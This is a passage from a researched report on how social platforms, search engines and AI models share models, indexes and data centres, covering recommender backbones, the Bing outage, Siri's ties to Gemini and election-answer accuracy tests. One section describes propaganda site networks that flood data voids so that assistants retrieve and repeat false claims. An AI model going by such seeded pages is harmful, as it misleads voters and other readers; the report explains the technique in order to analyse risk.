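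Open-weight models from China raise a different problem, because American companies already have copies. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the programming tool Cursor), which all use such models. The committees' Republican chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American networks bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. Their 12 recommendations, none of which is law yet, include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in a product, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

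The companies' own evidence suggests that a model is often easier to replace than a phone mast. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model that was part of a larger system, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

Finding the models may be harder. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it in a product that other companies buy. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and this became public only after an independent developer recognized the Moonshot model. A platform that bought such a product could be subject to a ban without knowing it.

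China could also restrict supply. The House committees say that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Companies could keep using the versions they had already downloaded but might not get later ones.

### A closed interface or an unmaintained copy

Platforms that rent a model and platforms that download one are exposed to different risks:

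| Event | Rented through an interface | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | Customers may get the new version without notice | Copies stay the same until their owners replace them |
| The developer ends the product | Every customer loses it on the same day | Copies keep working |
| A government bans the model | The vendor can cut customers off at once | Each owner has to find and remove its copies |
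| Someone finds a serious flaw | The vendor can fix it for everyone | Each owner has to hear about it and fix it |
| Abusive language changes | The vendor can retrain the model | Copies miss new terms unless their owners retrain them |

Downloading a model protects a platform from a sudden closure like Perspective's and from updates it didn't ask for. But the platform then has to maintain the model itself or find someone who will. A small forum that uses a downloaded filter because it has no engineers is unlikely to retrain it.

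An unmaintained filter gets worse slowly. Suppose a filter catches 80% of abusive posts when a platform installs it, and each month 1% of the abuse it can still detect shifts to new wording that it misses. After two years it will catch about 63%, and every other platform with an unmodified copy will miss the same new insults.

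## Recommendation feeds: in-house rankers on pretrained models

Large platforms rely less on outside suppliers for their feeds than for moderation. They train their own recommendation models on records of what their users watch, like and skip, which no supplier has. But YouTube, Snapchat and Netflix now build some of these models from pretrained language models, whose faults could carry over. Snapchat starts from Qwen3, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Chinese video app Kuaishou has built a recommender on the same family of models.

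### From candidates to an ordered feed

A feed has to choose from millions of posts each time someone opens the app, which is too many for a large model to score. Retrieval systems that use less computing power first pick a short list, and a post they miss can't appear, however well it would have ranked. X then drops duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, and posts from accounts the reader has blocked or muted.

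The ranker then scores each remaining post with a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of the reader's actions. X withheld the weights when it published its code in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026) but released them in August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a copied link and −234 for a report. Because the weights apply to probabilities, and a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, one report doesn't cancel 468 likes.

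Suppose the candidates include a holiday photo and an insulting post. With X's August weights, three of the predictions might add up like this:

| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Insult: probability | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.012 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
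| **Score** | | | **0.088** | | **0.053** |

The photo ranks first. If a fault made the ranker predict zero reports for every post, the photo would score 0.100 and the insult 0.170, so the insult would rank first. The feed would still load normally, and readers would have no obvious sign of the failure.

After scoring posts, X lowers those from accounts the reader doesn't follow, and further posts by the same author. A separate model spreads similar posts apart. The code can also lift new posts by small accounts to about 15th or 16th place, even if their predicted engagement might have ranked them lower. X may show a post labelled as spam to the author's followers while hiding it from other users. Because the author keeps getting likes from regular readers, a mistaken label is hard to notice.

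Platforms can change the weight on each prediction without retraining the ranker. X's system has added up weighted predictions since at least 2023, but the weight on replies fell from 13.5 to 5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread about a later release, Mick lists four increases since August in the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested". Two platforms that shared a ranker could therefore still order the same posts differently, much as two customers of the moderation company Hive can set different cut-offs.

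### Recommending by generating codes

YouTube's older retrieval system stores a separate list of numbers for each of millions of videos. These lists make up nearly all of the system's parameters, and the neural network that uses them accounts for only 0.4%. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement in which each video has a semantic ID, a short series of codes that reflects its content. A language model learns the codes like new words, then recommends videos by generating the codes that should come next.

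To make an ID, one model first turns the video into a list of numbers. A second model, the quantizer, finds the closest entry in a codebook, subtracts it, and looks up the remainder in another codebook. In a toy version, two numbers describe each video and each codebook has three entries:

| Code | First codebook | Second codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.2, 0.2) |
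| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −0.3) |

A video at (0.8, 0.3) is closest to (1, 0), so its first code is 1. Subtracting that entry leaves (−0.2, 0.3), which is closest to entry 2 in the second codebook, so the full ID is 1-2. A video at (0.7, 0.2) also gets 1-2. The recommender can't tell these two videos apart by their IDs, so something else has to choose between them.

Real systems have far more codes. Snapchat's three codebooks, with 1,024, 512 and 256 entries, allow 134 million different IDs, but only 32% of its videos have a unique ID, compared with about 97% at YouTube.

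The model reads a viewer's history as a sequence of IDs and predicts the next ID one code at a time. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that the first code is 1 and a 40% chance that it is 2. After 1, the likeliest second code is 2, at 50%. After 2, it is 3, at 90%. The two IDs then have these probabilities:

P(1-2) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

P(2-3) = 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

Always taking the most likely next code would lead to 1-2 and miss the better choice. The platforms therefore use beam search, which tracks several unfinished IDs at once (32 at Snapchat). Ordinary software then looks up the videos with the highest-scoring IDs. The model sometimes generates an ID that no video has, though less than 5% of the time at YouTube.

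### What the published systems are built on

YouTube's PLUM starts from a model in Google's Gemini 1.5 family. Google trained it further on about 260 billion tokens. Half of the examples came from viewing histories and half from titles, captions and other information about videos. Google then fine-tuned it to predict videos that people had clicked on. The model that YouTube tested trains on roughly 250 million examples a day.

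PLUM finds candidate videos, and other models rank them. In a live test, He and colleagues compared adding PLUM's candidates with adding the same number from the older system. PLUM raised the number of engaged users by 0.07% for long videos and 0.28% for Shorts, YouTube's short videos.

**Snapchat.** *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (Collins, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents SnapLGR, which closely follows PLUM's method and is built on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model. Snapchat first taught the model the new codes by having it write descriptions of videos from their IDs. It then retrained the whole model on viewing histories, and it updates the model every hour.

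SnapLGR uses another pretrained Qwen model to turn each video into numbers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the text descriptions. In a seven-day live test, SnapLGR raised viewing time by 0.37%, with a margin of error of 0.27 percentage points. The test replaced the codes, the model and the software that runs the system at the same time, so it doesn't show how much the language model contributed.

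**Netflix.** *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker built on an open-source language model, which the paper does not name. Netflix first adapts the model to its catalogue and its members' behaviour, then trains it again to rank titles. The ranker takes a member's history as ordinary text and scores the entire catalogue in one pass, without generating codes.

GenRec's second round of training used about a fortieth as many labelled examples as the older ranker did. In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, it improved the company's main measure by 0.006%. The gain is statistically significant at Netflix's scale, but a viewer would hardly notice it. Netflix doesn't rank posts from the public, so its results may not fully apply to social networks.

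**X.** The feed's recommendation model, Phoenix, finds posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow and ranks all the candidates. Its network design comes from Grok-1, but X (2026) mentions no shared weights in the notes published with its January code. The small trial model X released in May has two layers, far too few for a full-size language model. The production version is larger, but X has not disclosed a pretrained starting point for it. The feed likely uses a specialized model instead of the published Grok, according to an article from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research.

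| System | Job | Pretrained backbone | What the company trained on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLUM, YouTube | Finds candidates | Gemini 1.5 | The model, first on viewing histories and video information, then on clicks |
| SnapLGR, Snapchat | Finds candidates | Qwen3-0.6B | The new codes, then the whole model |
| GenRec, Netflix | Ranks titles | Open-source model, name undisclosed | The model, in two rounds |
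| Phoenix, X | Finds candidates and ranks them | None disclosed; the design comes from Grok-1 | The ranker, on users' reactions to posts |

### Sharing a design, weights or a running service

If two platforms share only a design, a crash at one can't spread to the other, and neither receives what the other's model has learned. They can still have the same flaw if the method is at fault. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that a Stanford-led study found X's feed treats outrage as interest. The social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argues that X's ranker has learned to favour whatever attracts reactions, and that populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of reactions through insults and disinformation. A rival that also ranked by predicted reactions could develop the same bias from its own users' data, even if it shared no components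 with X, and changing the backbone would not help either platform.

Platforms that share weights each run their own copy, so they can have the same blind spots, but a crash at one doesn't spread to the others. Li and colleagues mention that Kuaishou's OneRec-Think has a Qwen3 backbone, as Snapchat's SnapLGR does. They don't say which size OneRec-Think uses, and models of different sizes have different weights, so the two platforms may share less than the Qwen3 name suggests.

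Snapchat could probably manage without Qwen's weights. When Collins and colleagues trained the same network from random starting values, its 32 guesses included a correct ID in 34.1% of cases, compared with 34.7% for the full SnapLGR recipe. The old type of model reached 15.3% with the same codes, so nearly all of the improvement came from the network's design and larger size. In a separate test, replacing Qwen's description of videos with Snapchat's in-house one when making the codes reduced the number of right videos found by about 1.6%. If a ban on Chinese models covered Snapchat, the company would have to retrain, but its recommendations might get only slightly worse.

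A hosted service creates the closest tie, because an outage or a bad update reaches all its customers at once. Google doesn't publish Gemini's weights, so Snapchat presumably gets its video descriptions from Google's servers. If those servers stopped responding, old videos would keep their codes, but new ones would lack the usual description. A change in how Gemini describes videos would be harder to spot. It might give new videos different codes from similar older ones, making SnapLGR less likely to recommend both to the same people.

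X's feed may now rely on a running version of Grok too. Mick, who reads each release of X's code with help from Claude, reports that a Grok-based spam check labels posts that seem to push people to reply. The feed looks up these labels for the top 200 candidates. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies don't count toward such a post's score, though Mick could not confirm that X has switched this step on. If it has, a mistaken label from Grok would cut the holiday photo's score from 0.088 to 0.038, below the insult's 0.053, even if the ranker worked perfectly.

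### Does retraining remove inherited faults?

YouTube's experiments suggest that the starting point matters less as a model learns more from the platform's own data. He and colleagues trained four versions of PLUM and measured how often each had the right video among its ten suggestions:

| Starting point | Fine-tuning only | Further training on YouTube data, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 19% | 27% |
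| Gemini | 23% | 28% |

The advantage of starting from Gemini shrank from four points to one. If the original model's useful knowledge matters less after retraining, the model's faults may matter less too.

At Snapchat, Collins and colleagues checked whether the model represented the codes of videos with similar descriptions in similar ways. The correlation was 0.32 after the model had learned to describe videos from their codes, but fell to 0.17 after training on viewing histories. A model trained on viewing histories without the description training reached 0.16, so training on viewing histories had erased almost all of what the description training added. However, the model had only just learned those associations, and faults that Qwen picked up from its original training text may be more persistent.

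Feeds could inherit a bias toward content that is already popular from pretrained models. Li and colleagues found that off-the-shelf language models recommend globally popular titles too often, and Netflix retrains its model partly to correct this. GenRec's rankings improved, but the paper gives no separate figure for popularity bias. Viewing records could also reinforce the bias, since popular titles appear in them more often.

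YouTube's results show that a pretrained backbone doesn't have to make a feed narrower. For long videos, 95% of what viewers saw from PLUM was spread across 2.6 times as many different videos as with the older system. For Shorts, it was spread across 13 times as many.

These figures are all averages, so two models that each find the right video 28% of the time might fail the same viewers or different ones. YouTube and Snapchat both trained versions with and without a pretrained start and could have compared which videos each version missed, but they published only the overall scores. Testing whether a shared backbone makes different feeds overlook the same creators would require comparing models for several platforms.

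The hiring experiment by Krishnan and colleagues is a reason for caution, since copies of Llama 2 still shared mistakes after training on different firms' records. But those firms had 1.17 million applications in total, while PLUM trains on about 200 times as many examples every day. That much retraining may remove more of what the copies have in common. Bommasani and colleagues found lower overlap among fully fine-tuned models, which supports this possibility.

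Faults in the codes seem more likely to persist than faults in the language model, because SnapLGR learns viewing habits only as sequences of codes. If the Qwen model that describes videos can't distinguish two dialects, clips in both may get the same codes. In that case, retraining the recommender won't separate them.

Snapchat reduces this problem by training the quantizer on which videos the same people watch. This raised the share of videos with their own ID from 17% to about 31%. But the quantizer can't bring out differences that the Qwen model didn't record. Another platform that used the same model to describe its videos could miss the same differences, even if it trained its recommender from scratch.

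### One model family across a company's products

Google trained one PLUM model for both long videos and Shorts, and YouTube uses the PLUM system in several parts of its site. A bad update to that model could affect both formats, so a viewer who switched formats would still get the faulty model's suggestions. The sharing could go further, because several tasks can start from the same further-trained model, according to He and colleagues, who plan to try PLUM for ranking and personalized search. A creator whom the model overlooked might then be hard to find in search as well as in the feed.

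Netflix also wants many products to build on its adapted language model. The company updates that model less often than the rankers trained from it, so the model goes out of date. When the adapted model was new, ranking-specific training improved results by 35% to 50%. Two weeks later the improvement was about 80%, partly because the adapted model had less information about new titles and current tastes. Any product that used the older model without fresh training would be out of date in the same way.

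X uses Grok to translate posts, answer questions and produce the spam labels Mick describes. A Grok outage could interrupt all three at once while the ranker kept ordering posts. X would presumably still have the labels it had already stored, but new posts would go unlabelled, and people who relied on translation would be able to read fewer posts.

When a company shares one model across its own products, a failure in that model does not make its rivals fail. If YouTube's model failed, Snapchat's copy of Qwen would be unaffected. The danger is greater for people who get most of their news or entertainment from one company and think of its products as alternatives to each other.

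### How exposed feeds are

Feeds are well protected against a supplier's failure. The companies control the model copies or designs that the four systems run on, and they train the systems on data that nobody else has. The feeds also get candidates from sources other than these models. In YouTube's live test, PLUM's suggestions were added to an existing pool, and SnapLGR is one of several ways a video can reach the feed. X fetches posts from followed accounts without using its retrieval model, so the feed could still show those posts if the model failed.

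Snapchat has a further safeguard against short outages. It runs SnapLGR over users' histories once a day and stores the results, so the app could still show yesterday's suggestions after a crash. But an in-house ranker still needs a working data centre, as TikTok's failure in January 2026 showed.

This protection could weaken as platforms replace many small components with one large model. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system and that the ranker "does all the heavy lifting". That makes the system simpler but leaves fewer independent signals to offset the ranker's mistakes. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) cites Elon Musk's statement that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace the recommendation algorithm. If that version kept Grok's trained weights, the feed and the assistant could share weaknesses as well as a design.

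Li and colleagues expect recommendation systems to move from custom designs to shared foundation models, because a company can then add a new type of content without building another system. The approach is also becoming easier to copy, because Qwen3-0.6B is free and small, and Collins and colleagues have published their method. A platform with a few thousand users could start from the same model as Snapchat, but it would have far less viewing data for retraining, so more of the original model's faults would probably remain.

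## Search, AI answers and messaging: shared indexes and shared assistants

The companies that run the biggest feeds train their own ranking models, but many search services pay to use another company's index of the web. Building an index is expensive and few companies do it, so smaller search engines and chatbots have relied on results from Microsoft's Bing. Assistants can also depend on a rival. Apple developed the models behind its new Siri with Google, whose Android software competes with the iPhone.

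### From a web page to a written answer

A search engine first crawls the web: a program downloads a page, follows its links and downloads the pages they lead to. The engine then builds an index, which lists the pages that contain each word. A tiny index might have these entries:

| Word | Pages that contain it |
|---|---|
| Arizona | 2, 4, 5 |
| ballot | 1, 2, 4 |
| deadline | 2, 3, 4 |

A search for all three words returns pages 2 and 4. A ranking model orders them using signals such as how well the text fits the query and how many other sites link to the page. The order matters a great deal if page 2 describes a law that has since changed and page 4 describes the current one.

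For an AI-written answer, software passes the top pages to a language model, which writes a reply and usually cites some of them. A model that receives only page 2 will probably give an outdated answer, however capable it is.

A smaller search engine can pay a supplier to do the crawling, indexing and much of the ranking, and send each query to the supplier's API. It still designs its own site and decides what to record about its users. A chatbot can buy results from the same supplier and write the answer with its own model. The two services may look very different, but if the supplier drops a page from its index, neither will find that page through that supplier.

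### The Bing outage of May 2024

At about 1:30 a.m. Eastern time on 23 May 2024, Bing searches began to fail around the world. Microsoft's Copilot assistant, the search engines DuckDuckGo and Ecosia, and ChatGPT's web search all relied on Bing and failed with it, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing Search back online after 5-hour outage*.

| Service | What stopped working | Approximate length |
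|---|---|---|
| Bing | Web search | 5 hours |
| ChatGPT | Web browsing | 8 hours 40 minutes |
| DuckDuckGo and Ecosia | Web search | 9 hours, by which time both were coming back |
| Copilot | The assistant | Over 10 hours, with only a partial recovery by noon |

The ChatGPT figure comes from an OpenAI notice that the reporter Weatherbed quoted, and the Copilot figure from SiliconANGLE's *Global outages hit Microsoft Bing, DuckDuckGo, ChatGPT Search and Copilot* (2024). Reports differ on when the trouble started, but Bing's own site seems to have recovered hours before the services that relied on it. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Search Is Down; Takes Down DuckDuckGo, Ecosia, ChatGPT Search & More*, Microsoft moved requests to other parts of its system to speed up the repair. Customers without a second supplier had to wait.

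Google has its own index, so people could switch to it. Anyone who kept DuckDuckGo as a backup for Bing lost both.

DuckDuckGo showed an error message, so the failure was obvious. ChatGPT's outage was only partial, and it could presumably still answer from what its model had learned in training. Such answers can be poor. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models on questions about US elections. When a model cited no sources, probably because it had not searched the web, only a third of its answers were complete. For Spanish answers without sources, the share was below one in ten. The models that skip searches may be weaker, so losing search might do less damage to a better one. But a chatbot that keeps answering after losing its search index could give much worse answers without showing an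 error message.

### Microsoft closes its search interface

On 12 May 2025 Microsoft announced that it would close the Bing Search APIs on 11 August (PPC Land, 2025). Customers had three months to leave, much less than Jigsaw gave users of Perspective API. According to Neowin's *Microsoft pulls plug on Bing Search APIs*, developers had liked the service because it returned ad-free results from billions of pages, and because Google did not offer its results through an API. The closure covered existing customers as well as new ones, although Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* mentions reports that DuckDuckGo and other large customers would keep their access.

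Microsoft advised everyone else to move to a product called Grounding with Bing Search. PPC Land calculated that it costs 40% to 483% more, so a developer who had paid $1,000 a month would pay between $1,400 and $5,830.

The old service returned results that a developer could show as a list of links or pass to any language model. The replacement supplies web data to AI agents on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and a language model writes the agents' responses. A small search engine that needed only links had to look for another supplier. A chatbot developer that switched to the replacement now depends on Microsoft for both its index and the system that runs its agent, so one failure at Microsoft could disable both.

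If those reports are right, DuckDuckGo still shares an index with Bing. The supplier is harder to identify for most chatbots, because citations show which pages a chatbot used but not whose index they came from. Two chatbots that cite different pages may be drawing on the same set of results.

### Which company's model writes the answer

Google's Gemini models write the answers in both AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, and AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described the two as one search experience. The separate Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Chatbots have not replaced ordinary searching, at least at Google. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026)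 cites the company's chief executive as saying that its search queries are growing at the fastest annual rate in five years.

The iPhone's AI now depends partly on Gemini. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple released the new assistant, Siri AI, on 14 September. It began as a test version in English, with five more languages due in October, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026). It was not available to people in the European Union at launch, which Apple blames on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law.

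It is unclear how much of Gemini is in Siri. In June, MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026) described models that Apple and Google had developed together. A day later, Apple's Amar Subramanya described a narrower role for Google, saying that Apple had trained the models on proprietary data and refined them with outputs from Gemini, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Refining a model with another's outputs, called distillation, teaches it to imitate the other model's answers without copying its weights.

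Subramanya was talking about the four models that run on Apple's own chips. A fifth, the most capable, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Apple uses it for complex reasoning and for tasks that require Siri to operate other software. All five were developed from the same starting model, but it is unclear from Apple's account whether that was a version of Gemini.

If the Gemini app crashed, Siri could keep working, because Apple has its own models. A failure in Google's cloud could stop Siri's hardest tasks while simple ones continued on the phone. Mistakes may last longer than outages, because a model that learned from Gemini's answers could have learned some of Gemini's errors and would keep them after Google had corrected Gemini. An iPhone owner who checks Siri's answer in the Gemini app is therefore not getting a fully independent opinion.

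| Assistant | Model family | Known tie to another company |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini app | Gemini | None found for the model |
| Siri AI | Apple Foundation Models | Learned from Gemini's outputs; hardest tasks run in Google's cloud |
| ChatGPT | GPT | Relied on Bing for web search in 2024 |
| Copilot | GPT-4 at the end of 2023; current model not established | OpenAI supplied GPT-4 |
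| Meta AI | Muse Spark | None found for the model |
| Grok | Grok | None found for the model |

Copilot users may not know which model they are using. When European broadcasters tested assistants in 2025, they recorded GPT-4o for the free version of ChatGPT and 2.5 Flash for Gemini, but could only write "default" for Copilot and for Perplexity, a search chatbot.

### What encryption leaves for AI models to read

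Many messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, so only the participants' devices can decrypt the messages. Neither the company that relays the messages nor a hosted moderation service such as Hive can run a classifier on the text. The practice is spreading, and in May 2026 Apple began testing it for RCS, the successor to SMS text messages.

Encryption still leaves room for AI models:

| Function | What the model can read | Where it can run |
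|---|---|---|
| Spam detection from behaviour | How often an account writes to strangers, for example | The company's servers |
| Spam detection from text | Messages on the device, or copies that a recipient reports | The phone; a server for reported copies |
| Translation and summaries | Messages after the phone has decrypted them | The phone, or a server if the phone sends it the text |
| Built-in assistant | Whatever the user sends to it | Usually a server |

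A phone can do much of this by itself. Apple's smaller on-device model has 3 billion parameters. The larger one has 20 billion, normally too many for a phone's memory, so Apple keeps the full model in storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, depending on the request. The larger model handles dictation and speech, and only Apple's most capable devices can run it.

Harder requests go to servers in a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple promises that the system never stores personal data or shares it with anyone, including Apple itself. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that Apple now tells users when a feature uses Google's servers. Some server features also have daily limits, so a person can lose access to them for the rest of the day even when nothing has broken.

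A model on the phone keeps working when a server fails, but it can expose otherwise separate apps to the same failure. Apple's models summarize notifications, and Apple offers developers a framework for using its models in their own apps. Two rival messaging apps could encrypt their messages separately and still have the same Apple model summarize them. If an update made the model drop the word "not" from some summaries, users of both apps would see the mistake. The messages would still arrive intact, so users could open them to read what the sender wrote.

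When someone writes to Meta AI in WhatsApp, Meta's servers have to read the request to answer it. If Meta AI failed, people should still be able to message each other, but they could no longer use it to look things up in any Meta app that relied on the same servers.

### When assistants read the same bad pages

Assistants with separate models and indexes can still repeat the same false claim if they find it on the same websites. Propagandists can exploit this with networks of sites, written mainly for crawlers, that publish the same claim many times. The method works best in what researchers call a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little. If a network publishes 50 copies of a false article on a subject with 950 reliable articles, the copies make up 5% of the total. With only ten reliable articles, they would make up 83%. A search engine can detect copies and rank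 them lower, but in a data void there are few other pages to show instead.

The size of the problem is hard to establish. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

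Much of that rise may have come from chatbots answering more questions. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) notes that they declined 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and none a year later. In 2024, they gave answers containing a false claim to 18% of all the questions, or 26% of those they answered. If they had answered the rest and got them wrong equally often, the overall 2024 figure would also have been 26%. That accounts for about half of the increase, and for more if the chatbots had been declining the questions they were most likely to get wrong.

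The figure was much lower in the election test. De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models leading questions based on false or misleading claims, for example that officials had tampered with voter rolls. The models endorsed the claim in only 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. But the claims mostly concerned well-known controversies that journalists had already investigated, so they were far from data voids. The models did worse on vaguer claims. Five of the six failed to refute one about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's postal votes) in North Carolina.

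They also found no sign in the models' citations that anyone had successfully manipulated the training data. Government sites made up 60% of the citations for ordinary voting questions, and civic non-profits another 25%. This is reassuring about the pages the models looked up, but it is weaker evidence about the training data, because a model can repeat something it learned in training while citing a respectable page.

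NewsGuard's 35% figure is an average, so it can't show whether the chatbots repeated the same false claims or whether asking a second one would have helped.

### Do assistants get the same questions wrong?

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest test of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sources, context, and whether the answers confused fact with opinion or editorialized.

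They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The rate was 76% for Gemini and between 30% and 37% for the other three assistants. Most of that gap came from Gemini's sources, which were missing, wrong or impossible to check in 72% of its answers. The four assistants were similar in accuracy, with significant errors in 18% to 22% of answers. The share of BBC-rated answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months.

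Some questions caused trouble for every assistant. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. All four assistants had trouble answering questions about the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named him as the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

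The EBU didn't publish how often all four assistants failed on the same question. Some questions were much harder than others, so even unrelated assistants would have failed on some of the same ones.

The election test is more informative because it reports how many answers to the hardest questions were wrong. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search on. They first wrote out the correct answers from official sources. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% were correct but left out something important, and 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The models from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete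 answers fell to 55%, mostly because answers left out more details.

These figures may not match what voters saw. The researchers reached five of the models through developers' interfaces instead of the consumer apps, asked each question only once, and chose states whose rules had recently changed or were in dispute. Other tests used different standards. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a Forum AI study found a factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' election answers. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers and identified missing information as a greater concern than false statements.

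Six models each answered 150 questions in English and Spanish, giving 12 answers per question. About 15% of all answers were outdated or wrong, but on four questions, between seven and nine of the 12 were. If the errors had fallen on questions at random, there would have been only about a 10% chance of even one question with seven or more bad answers. A model may well repeat its English mistake in Spanish, but even if every model always did so, chance would produce only about one such question.

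The most likely cause is outdated information. Arizona lets voters confirm their identity after the election if officials can't match the signature on their postal ballot. Five of the six models gave the deadline as five business days after Election Day, which had been the rule for federal elections, but the 2026 deadline was five calendar days. Election Day was Tuesday, 3 November, so the correct deadline was 8 November, not 10 November. A voter who checked with a second chatbot would probably have got the same wrong date, unless the second chatbot was Gemini.

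Pennsylvania's rules had also changed after a court ruled in 2025 that officials could not reject a postal ballot only because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong. All six models gave the old rule in at least one language. Fortune (2024) reported that in an earlier test, before the 2024 primaries, four of five chatbots made the same error about voter registration in Nevada.

The models also often left out information they could evidently find, which outdated pages don't explain. Utah asks postal voters for four identifying digits but can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the nine answers to broader questions about postal voting that mentioned the digits, only four also mentioned the signature check.

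Consulting a second assistant helps more when the first one's mistake comes from the model than when it comes from the web. The choice of assistant mattered more in Ohio, where, counting both languages, 83% of the best model's answers were accurate and complete, compared with 30% of the worst model's. In Arizona no model exceeded 70%, and the gap between best and worst was 23 percentage points. De la Fuente and colleagues think the Arizona models lacked up-to-date information that was easy to find. If so, one clear and current page on an official website might correct the answers of several companies' assistants at once.

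## Data centres, clouds and networks under rival services

Rival assistants may run in the same data centre even if each has its own model and index. On 3 September 2026, Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, and ChatGPT began to fail just over an hour later. Four months earlier, Anthropic, which makes Claude, had agreed to rent computers from the company that makes Grok. It is still unclear whether the failures were connected, partly because AI companies disclose little about where their models run.

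### What it takes to serve a model

A question sent to an assistant first crosses the network, often through a content delivery company such as Cloudflare. The assistant's routing software then checks who the user is and picks a group of chips that has the right model loaded.

A large model runs on a group of chips because it doesn't fit on one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone require 13 chips, which have to exchange results for every word the model writes. A slow network inside the data centre can therefore stop a model even if every chip works. In March 2026, poor network performance between parts of Anthropic's serving system caused errors in two Claude models for nearly ten hours, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026). Engineers ended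 the incident by moving the work to healthy machines.

The chips also need power and cooling. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has computing power equal to about 276,000 H100s and draws 340 megawatts for its computers alone, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the site's usable capacity fell by about a quarter in autumn 2025, while the owner was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers.

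Control software tracks which machines are available and directs other programs to them. An error in this software can take a whole region out of service without damaging any equipment, as happened at Amazon in October 2025.

### Why a lost site is hard to replace

If a company has k data centres of equal size, the others can absorb the loss of one only if each normally runs at no more than

(k − 1)/k

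of its capacity. With four sites, that is 75%, so the company pays for the equivalent of one whole site that it doesn't normally use. Epoch AI puts the cost of building and equipping Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion, which is a lot to spend on insurance.

Suppose the company runs its four sites at 90% of capacity instead. They carry 3.6 sites' worth of requests, but if one fails, the other three can handle only 3. The company has to turn away a sixth of all requests or make everyone wait. Users who get an error often try again, which adds to the load.

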